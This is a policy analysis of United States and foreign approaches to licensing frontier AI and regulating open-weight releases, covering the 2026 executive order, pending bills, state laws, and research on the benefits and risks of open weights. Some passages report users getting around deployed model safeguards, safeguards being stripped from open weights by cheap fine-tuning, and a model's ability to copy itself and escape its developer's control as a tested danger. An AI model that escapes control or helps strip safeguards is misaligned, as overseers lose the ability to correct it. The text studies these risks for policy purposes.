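In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits, and safety standards that included tests for specific dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape its developer's control. A week later, OpenAI added that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a "significant capability threshold" without licenses or audits. This left room for open release, but OpenAI did not say where the threshold should be.

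That July, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several universities made a fuller case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). They gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and a developer may not notice them before release. Nobody knows how to reliably stop people from misusing a model once they have access to it. Models also spread, because developers publish the weights, thieves steal them or competitors reproduce the work. *Frontier AI Regulation* recommended safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, and some means of enforcement. Its strictest option was to require licenses for training and release, which it warned could protect large companies from competition.

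CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government then grew more worried about overregulation and opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. In January 2025, President Trump repealed President Biden's 2023 order, which had required developers to report on very large training runs.

### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that reportedly found security flaws in widely used software that human researchers had missed for decades. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release publicly and gave access only to the US government and a few dozen security and technology companies.

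The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary pre-release review. The agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government can choose those partners together.

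The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was unusually helpful for making a biological weapon but only average at hacking would not qualify.

The order expressly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or distributing models. An article in Just Security argues that the order still lays the groundwork for a mandatory system, because a regulator would need a test like the order's to tell when a model had become dangerous.

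The arrangement soon came under strain. Anthropic gave the government a preview of Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards for public use, and then released it. Within days, users were reported to be able to get around the safeguards. On June 12 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from the model and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government let a small group of vetted users return to Mythos on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30.

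OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The wide release was approved on July 8, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### Did voluntary review become licensing?

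Critics on the left and the right think the US now has a de facto licensing system for AI models. The left-leaning Center for American Progress accepts that no single step created one but argues that the steps together amount to one. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the right-leaning policy writer Dean Ball said the system was in substance "de facto involuntary licensing" and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took OpenAI's delay to show that Anthropic had not been a special case.

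They are right about the practical effect, because a company that expects to lose its foreign customers at 90 minutes' notice will wait for approval even if the law lets it proceed. The Center for American Progress also claims that the government was punishing companies for refusing its requests, but Anthropic's experience fits that claim less well. Anthropic had shown the government Fable before releasing it, and lost access anyway. The center concedes that the action may have been legitimate, but suspects a worse motive partly because the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February over how the military could use its models.

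The legal basis is weaker than the practical effect. Another article in Just Security argues that the president could not have created a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to run one. No court did so in June, because Anthropic chose to negotiate instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access to the models, did sue.

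Informal approval also protects a company less than a license would, because a license applicant can read the requirements and appeal a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still could not tell which models it covered. In the Center for American Progress article, Conner also imagines an administration giving early access to only one political party. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) fears that the government would use pre-approval to punish companies it dislikes. Neither has shown that this has happened, though secrecy would make it hard to detect.

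The administration's AI task force has since also asked frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Three bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues find the same basic structure in all three bills. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

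The MONITOR Act, which Democratic Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced on December 3, goes furthest toward a license. A developer of an advanced model would need approval before releasing it, which in Biber and Ruhl's terms is a specific permit. Private bodies called independent verification organizations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. With a statute, a rejected company could at least hold the regulator to the law's terms.

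The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is sponsored by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

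The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI-testing office, limit how fast a company's models improve or how much it puts into developing them. CAISI could also require human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research. A radio license has no close equivalent, since the FCC does not limit how quickly a manufacturer improves its radios.

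*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlines a bill with civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers. The emergency authority would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. By comparison, the announcement of Mythos and the approval of GPT-5.6 were about three months apart.

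The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would have required independent audits, incident reports and risk-management plans, with stricter duties for larger developers. Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined, relies on independent verification organizations and has no binding federal safety standards. If a regulator can block "dangerous" models without a binding standard for danger, it will rely heavily on its own judgment in each case.

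In June, Anthropic's chief executive called for regulation that could block unsafe releases. But the company has also circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act. He thought it might even make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were, and suspected that business interests had prevailed.

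### State laws and preemption

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their common subjects as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, none of which requires a license.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations (single additions or multiplications). Before releasing a new model, a developer must publish a report on it, but the state cannot stop the release. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they can be fined up to $1 million for a violation of the law.

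Each large developer writes its own framework, so the law's effect depends on whether anyone checks that the company follows it. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argued that how California carries out the law would affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

| | Who tests the model | What the developer needs before release | Who can block the release |
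|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order (in force) | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nothing | Nobody, under the order itself |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Independent verification organizations | Government approval | The government |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | A model that meets government safety standards | The Commerce Secretary |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (bill) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standard to meet | The government |
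| California's SB 53 (in force) | The developer | A published report on the model | Nobody |

None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A different bill that senators were discussing in September would have let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). It would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles for a bill, including a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in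 AI safety framework* (2026)).

### Which models are covered?

SB 53 uses computing power as its trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A common approximation for the total is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. This version has 405 billion weights, so the training took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. That is below California's threshold but above the European Union's threshold of $10^{25}$.

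Computing power is only a rough sign of danger. Better methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a small specialized model could be more dangerous in its field than a large general one. The executive order avoids this problem by testing what a model can do, but a developer can't know the result until the model exists. The EU combines both approaches, since the European Commission can also designate a model below its threshold if the model's abilities justify it.

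### What happens when the weights are public?

The executive order does not mention open weights. Neither does the SAFE sponsors' announcement or Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills. But each kind of rule would affect an open-weight model differently.

Under the executive order, an American company could publish the weights of a model as capable as Mythos without asking permission. If officials then found a serious problem, they could not repeat what they did with Fable, because Anthropic could shut Fable off only because it controlled the servers the model ran on. American export rules also generally exclude technology that anyone can obtain freely. A January 2025 rule on AI exports, which the Trump administration soon dropped, would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but not published weights.

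Under a system like MONITOR's, the company would need approval, but the regulator could not usefully withdraw it once the weights were published. SAFE's evaluators would have more time to find problems because they would see the model before the company used it internally. An emergency order could still stop the company until it published the weights.

SAFE's liability rule could also burden open-weight developers more, because they usually can't see how other people use their copies of a model. How much more would depend on whether the final text holds the original developer responsible for those copies.

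Gradual release is also harder with open weights. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a few partners 12 days before the government cleared it for everyone. A partner that received weights could leak them, so a developer would do better to offer the model on its own servers first and publish the weights later.

SB 53 requires the same report at release from a company that publishes its model's weights as from one that hosts its model, because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. To protect developers, the Center for American Progress wants any federal restriction on a model, including an open-weight one, to come with public disclosure and a right to go to court.

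### Exemptions in Europe and China

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its requirements. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. Article 53 frees a developer from both duties if it publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a license that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The developer must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data.

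Open-weight models don't qualify under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines if their licenses limit commercial use or the number of users. Meta's Llama licenses, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes above $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. According to the law's preamble, early notice is especially important for models due for open release, because the rules are harder to enforce afterward. The developer does not need a license, but the Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. If the weights are already published, such an order would mostly just stop the developer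 from distributing them further.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 are meant to keep technology from leaving the country, so their purpose differs from that of a safety license. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. A new open release might therefore still need some form of permission. The draft lets foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps, the kind of access the United States cut off in June.

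These exemptions matter to American licensing because a license requirement binds only developers within the government's reach. If a Chinese company publishes a model's weights on a foreign website, an American regulator cannot block the release by refusing a license. It could try to stop American companies from hosting or selling the model, but that would require a separate rule.

### Who answers for a modified copy?

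The law has to specify whether a fine-tuned version of a published model counts as a new model and who is responsible for it. Lawmakers in California and Europe have also based this on the amount of computing power used.

| | When the person who modifies a model takes on the developer's duties |
|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | After fine-tuning with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, at a cost above $10 million |
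| California's SB 53 | After using more than $10^{26}$ operations |
| EU guidelines | After using more than a third of the original model's training operations |

These rules sensibly exempt a hospital or a student who makes small changes, but they also don't cover the changes regulators worry about most. For example, fine-tuning the large Llama model on 10 million tokens to make it answer requests it was trained to refuse takes about $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations by the same formula. The EU's threshold for that model would be about 500,000 times higher, and California's thresholds are higher still.

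If the person who removes the safeguards has no duties as a developer, those duties fall either on the original developer or on nobody. The FCC's rule for modified routers holds whoever made the change responsible. Applying the same rule to AI would be fairer to the original developer, but it would work only if somebody could find the person who removed the safeguards.

### Would licensing end open release?

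California has already debated this issue over SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used over $10^{26}$ operations. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down completely, but they would not have needed a license.

Open-source advocates objected that nobody can shut down a model that other people have downloaded. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would hurt open development and blame developers for what others did with their work. In response, Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown duty would cover only models still under the developer's control, and anybody who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model would take over responsibility for the result. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin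 Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it judged models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

Wiener's amendments answered the objection about shutdown but only part of the one about responsibility. The original developer still had to take reasonable care over cheaper modifications, including ones that removed safeguards. This would have been easy for a model with no dangerous abilities to uncover, but a careful developer of a model like Mythos might have concluded that it could not publish the weights at all.

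The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have answered a related worry about small companies. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a supporter explains that the bill applies only to developers with large research budgets, so "smaller innovators" can keep building new technology. That would protect a startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model, but not its supply of new models, which often come from large developers.

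Whether a license would end open release therefore depends mainly on what the regulator tests. If it tests an open-weight model with its safeguards, the model may pass even though users can easily remove them. If it tests the model without safeguards, the most capable models could fail, while weaker ones could still be published. OpenAI's 2023 threshold would have worked in much the same way. The dispute would then be over how dangerous a model has to be before its weights must stay private.

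## What is known about the benefits and risks of releasing weights?

Any threshold for keeping weights private gives up some benefits of open release to prevent some misuse. Researchers have measured the prices and hacking capabilities of open-weight models fairly well, but they know much less about how much good or harm a single release does.

### Adoption and price

Download counts are easy to find but are a poor measure of how much a model is used, because one download can lead to a single experiment or to a product with a million users. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) report in *Beyond the Binary* that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. Five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

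OpenRouter, which routes customers' requests to hundreds of models, has better data because it records how much each model processes and at what price. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied its records from May to September 2025. Open models handled about 21 percent of the tokens but earned 4 percent of the revenue. Their average price, weighted by use, was $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models. On a test of PhD-level science questions, they averaged about 90 percent of the closed models' score.

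Competition among hosts explains much of the price gap. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from China, and customers could pick the cheapest, while the five services that offered Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4 all charged the same price. Publishing weights can therefore create a competitive market even when very few companies can afford to train such a model.

Open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter has since grown much larger, reaching 69.1 percent by mid-2026, according to an investor's blog post, *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. At the average prices of summer 2025, that share would bring in only about 22 percent of revenue. OpenRouter also carries roughly 1 percent of the market or less, and its customers can switch models more easily than most. But open models show signs of growth elsewhere. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues,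 2026) cites a figure from Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, of more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's developer service had handled in late March.

The best open models are no longer as cheap as the 2025 averages suggest. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the leading open model cost 60 percent as much as the leading closed one. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it has no reason to understate the saving.

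### What would people save by switching?

Nagle and Yue estimated that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by using open models more. They looked for closed models that an open model beat on both price and test scores. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B, for example, outscored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on two tests at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 had far more users. If everyone on OpenRouter who used a beaten model had switched, spending there would have fallen by 70.6 percent in the median case. Nagle and Yue then applied that percentage to the whole market, which they estimated at $35.1 billion.

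Their calculation contains a hidden third factor:

$$\text{savings} = M \times u \times s$$

Here $M$ is the size of the market and $u$ is the share of spending that would disappear if everyone switched to open models. The unstated factor, $s$, is the fraction of those savings that comes from work the open model would do equally well. Nagle and Yue in effect set $s$ to 1.

| Market and saving rate | s = 1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.1 |
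|---|---|---|---|
| $35.1 billion, 57.4% (their lowest) | $20.1 billion | $10.1 billion | $2.0 billion |
| $35.1 billion, 70.6% (their preferred) | $24.8 billion | $12.4 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $60.4 billion, 80% (their highest) | $48.3 billion | $24.2 billion | $4.8 billion |

The estimate of market size is shaky because it extrapolates from $8.6 billion in the first half of the year and implies that spending triples in the second half. The value of $s$ matters more, and nobody has measured it. Customers who paid several times as much for a lower-scoring model may have been careless, or they may have wanted reliability, better results on their own tasks, or a supplier their lawyers would accept. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they can't separate these reasons with their data, and describe the $24.8 billion as the value customers placed on everything except price and test scores.

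Their other estimate is more relevant to a decision about licensing. Without open models, their users would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more in 2025, assuming they moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. That is at most a twentieth of the headline figure, because few people used open models and some closed ones were also cheap. The amount is probably higher now that use has grown. The estimate leaves out people who run models on their own computers, companies that fine-tune them, and any pressure that open models put on the prices of closed ones.

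When customers save money by using open-weight models, the companies that train closed models lose revenue. They would have kept some of that revenue as profit and spent some on their next model.

### Research and local uses

Some safety research is impossible without weights. Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal numbers produce its behavior, but a hosted service normally shows them only the model's answers. One team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies partly on open weights for its work, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Outsiders also need weights to learn how well a model's safety training survives fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken safety training, which is useful information for any company that adapts a model.

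No one can repeat a model's original training from its weights alone. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full recipe for its training data. Without that recipe, an outside researcher who finds a bias in a model often can't tell where the bias came from.

Mozilla also gives examples of uses that a distant commercial host might never have supported. In East Africa, farmers can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. A hospital or government office may also want a model that no supplier can change or discontinue.

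Many of these uses don't need a frontier model. The cassava model is small enough to run on a phone, so a licensing requirement for the most capable models would not apply to it. The stronger arguments for publishing frontier weights are that it would help research on frontier models, increase competition at the top of the market, and let defenders run a capable model on their own machines.

Users also cannot count on companies to keep releasing weights. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to the developer. Companies seem to release weights mainly for longer-term reasons, and they could stop if those reasons weakened.

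### Marginal risk

A dangerous open-weight model can add little risk if people can already do the same harm with other tools. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that the debate should focus on the added risk from a release, or marginal risk.

Suppose 100 groups want to commit a certain kind of fraud, and 20 of them could succeed with existing tools. If a new open-weight model raises that number to 22, the marginal risk is two more successful frauds, even if all 22 groups use the model.

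The marginal risk of a release depends on the baseline. If 10 groups could have carried out a fraud before any AI models existed, 20 could just before the release, and 22 can after it, a critic could say that AI has added 12 frauds, while the developer says that its model added two. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that such comparisons can mislead because people rarely agree on a baseline. Small increases also add up. If ten successive releases each raise the number of successful groups by a tenth, the number grows from 20 to about 52, even though every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk.

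Marginal risk is still the right measure for a single release, since blocking a model does little good if people can already download an equally capable one. But a regulator who looks only at one release at a time will miss the total risk from all releases.

### What tests before release found

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure the worst case by training a version to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber misuse. It then compared this version with other open and closed models. According to Zhang, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge. Leading open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little biological capability to what open models already offered, and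 published the weights.

That was a reasonable reading of the marginal risk, but the best models in the test, both open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. The release added little risk partly because earlier releases had already increased it a lot.

Government institutes have focused on hacking. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model while it was still hosted only and published their results on July 23 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

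One test measured how well Kimi K3 could build attacks on 41 known flaws in a part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. But Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, the most serious stage, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the most capable American models to between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would have been harder to break into.

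The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards for these tests. This is the right way to compare ability, but it understates how useful Kimi K3 is to an ordinary attacker, who would face those safeguards when using a closed model. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An open-weight model can therefore add risk even when it is clearly weaker than the best closed models.

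Anthropic found a similar weakness in GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The same techniques all failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai and sells only hosted access. The difference in safeguards also matters less than it seems, because people can remove even good safeguards from downloaded weights.

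A low test score is weaker evidence than a high one. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it didn't tune the models for the tasks, as a determined attacker might. Zhang reports that David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's parliament that existing tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it is safe."

The tests also can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. Both can use a cheap model. AISI compared Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek's open V4-Pro on tasks that both solved every time, and calculated that at the developers' advertised prices each task cost an average of $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to fix all of them and get the fixes to users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could exploit some flaws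 at modest cost after fixes were public but before users had received them. Defenders can shorten that period by sending out updates faster.

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. That is some evidence of safety, but those models were much weaker than today's, and developers can't see how people use copies on private machines.

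### After the weights are public

A developer can't withdraw published weights, because every copy runs without contacting the developer. A hosted model's filters, monitoring and user bans run on the developer's computers, so they don't apply to downloaded copies. Those copies keep the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but others can undo that training.

Large models are hard to run, which limits who can misuse them directly. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists a minimum of 217 gigabytes for that model, far more than a normal laptop can handle. The skill needed to alter a model is a weaker barrier because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download.

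A developer that discovers a serious problem after releasing a model's weights can still take down its own copy, ask Hugging Face and hosting companies to do the same, publish a corrected version and warn the people most at risk. These steps would reach many law-abiding users, who tend to get models from a few well-known sites. The developer can also watch for abuse on its own hosted version, which may reveal what people are doing with private copies, and decide not to publish the next model.

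License terms do little to stop people who ignore them. According to Özcan and colleagues, Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though its license prohibited military use. Developers can also try to build in an identifying mark that survives copying, but the mark is harder to preserve when users control the software.

### How far behind are open models?

The most recent estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares models on an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model with an equal or better score and counted the days between the two. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

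The lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag then grew by one day each day because no better open model appeared.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones also depend on the test. The research group Epoch AI uses its own broad index, and its analyst Barry used a version of it for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, separated nine public benchmarks from eight private ones.

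| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

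The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that some open models do better on familiar tests than on new work. The Interconnects newsletter article *What comes next with open models* likewise argues that public benchmarks miss many of the closed models' recent improvements. Closed developers may also have stronger unreleased models, which public comparisons can't include.

The lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones shrank a good deal after 2024, when Epoch AI put it at 5 to 22 months depending on the task. It has shown no clear trend since. Epoch AI's average estimate rose slightly between October 2025, when it was three months, and 2026, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months.

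### Why a few months matter

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time. When Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026, it let trusted organizations use the model to look for flaws in important software. Fasano and colleagues say these organizations found more than 10,000 flaws before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, less than five months later. By Barry's measure, GLM-5.3 matched closed models from about the time of Mythos or slightly before, so Anthropic's claim that comparable models "have now arrived" may be a little early. Defenders got a head start in either case, but its value depends on how many of those flaws software makers fixed and how many users installed the fixes.

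The same lag limits what one country can achieve by restricting its own developers. If the United States had barred American companies in December 2026 from publishing weights as capable as Ergo's, anyone could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months ahead of Ergo. The ban would have deprived users of an American alternative without making the best model available to attackers any less capable.

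Restricting hosted models has a different effect because they are the most capable. A developer that delays or limits a leading model can keep its abilities from most attackers until an open-weight model catches up. This may also slow the developers who are catching up, since some of them train their models on the outputs of closed ones. According to Interconnects, this copying is getting harder as developers rely more on complex training environments that outsiders never see.

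A ban on open release would achieve more if the United States and China both adopted one, because their companies publish the leading open-weight models. Even then, it would mostly delay the open release of equally capable models, unless other countries were unable to catch up.

### Between full release and none

Developers can use a staged release, in which they start with a hosted model and publish the weights later. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, KIberblick reports. Vetted security partners tested it first, then other users got hosted access, and Z.ai published the weights on August 28.

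Two weeks was enough time to do some testing but not to fix many problems, as Anthropic's results showed a month later. Staged release helps most if a bad test result can still stop the weights from being released. The institutes that tested Kimi K3 published their findings four days before Moonshot's deadline and had no power to delay the release.

Vetted access gives weights, or a close look at the model's internals, only to approved researchers and auditors. This preserves much of the research benefit but little of the price competition. The risk is that the weights leak, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, and copies were circulating publicly about a week later. Letting researchers work on the developer's computers is safer, but the developer can then see what its critics are studying and decide who gets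 access.

A developer can also release some components and keep others closed. It could publish its training code, a description of its data and its test results without the weights, or publish the weights of a smaller model. Outsiders could then check more of the developer's claims, but they couldn't run the main model themselves.

Tse and colleagues recommend full release if a model would remain acceptably safe even after someone stripped its safeguards, staged or restricted release in a middle zone of risk, and no release above certain red lines. They set lower limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and want the heaviest testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones. Models "well below the frontier" would need only light checks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind the frontier at release and ahead of every other open-weight model, and it isn't obvious where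 a model like that belongs in this scheme.

The most promising way to make full release safer is to remove dangerous material from the training data, since stripping a model's safeguards can't restore knowledge it never had. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained this way resisted later tampering much better and did no worse on unrelated tasks. Users can still supply the missing information in a prompt or let the model search for it. The method suits biology better than hacking, because a model finds software flaws with much the same skills it uses to program.

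## Which spectrum lessons hold for frontier AI?

Former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler compared AI licenses with radio licenses in a February 2024 Brookings article. He argued that licenses would enrich the companies that already led the industry, and that freely available models would allow "pirate AI", much as cheap transmitters allow pirate radio. He wanted a new federal agency to set standards of behavior for everyone who provides AI, rather than license a few large developers.

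### Wheeler's argument since 2024

Wheeler's experience was mostly with exclusive licenses. A fitness license for AI would favor large companies mainly through the cost of applying. So far, the government's informal approvals have instead held back the leading companies. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two best models for more than two weeks and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, while smaller rivals carried on.

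Even so, Anthropic supports a statutory power to block unsafe releases if the process is fair and transparent, according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic may expect to pass tests that smaller rivals can't afford, or it may prefer a statute to 90 minutes' notice. Radio's history shows how hard it is to tell from a rule's supporters who will gain from it. ProMarket points out that many industries wanted radio regulation in the 1920s, including radio manufacturers, who worried that stations would move to wavelengths their sets couldn't receive.

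When Wheeler warned about pirate AI in 2024, he described open models as smaller and weaker but good enough for many jobs, and he quoted a leaked Google email about what one person could do with "a beefy laptop." His warning is more serious now because the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one, so an unlicensed user could do far more than he described. It is less serious in another way, because running a leading open model takes a server with hundreds of gigabytes of memory, and the companies that rent out such servers are easier to find than a person with a laptop.

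Pirate broadcasting also differs legally from downloading an open model. A pirate breaks the law by transmitting, but someone who downloads a model that a Chinese company has lawfully published breaks no law unless Congress bans the download or the use. A license requirement for developers would ban neither.

The effect of Wheeler's call for standards that bind everyone depends on whether "everyone" includes users as well as makers. The giggling toy in his article had to meet the FCC's limits, but only its maker had to ensure that it did. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, discuss a Texas bill that would have bound users too. HB 1709 would have required businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects decisions such as hiring. On their reading, a small company that advertised a job on social media might have needed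 both, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A court might have rejected that reading, but a small company would have had to risk breaking the law or pay a lawyer.

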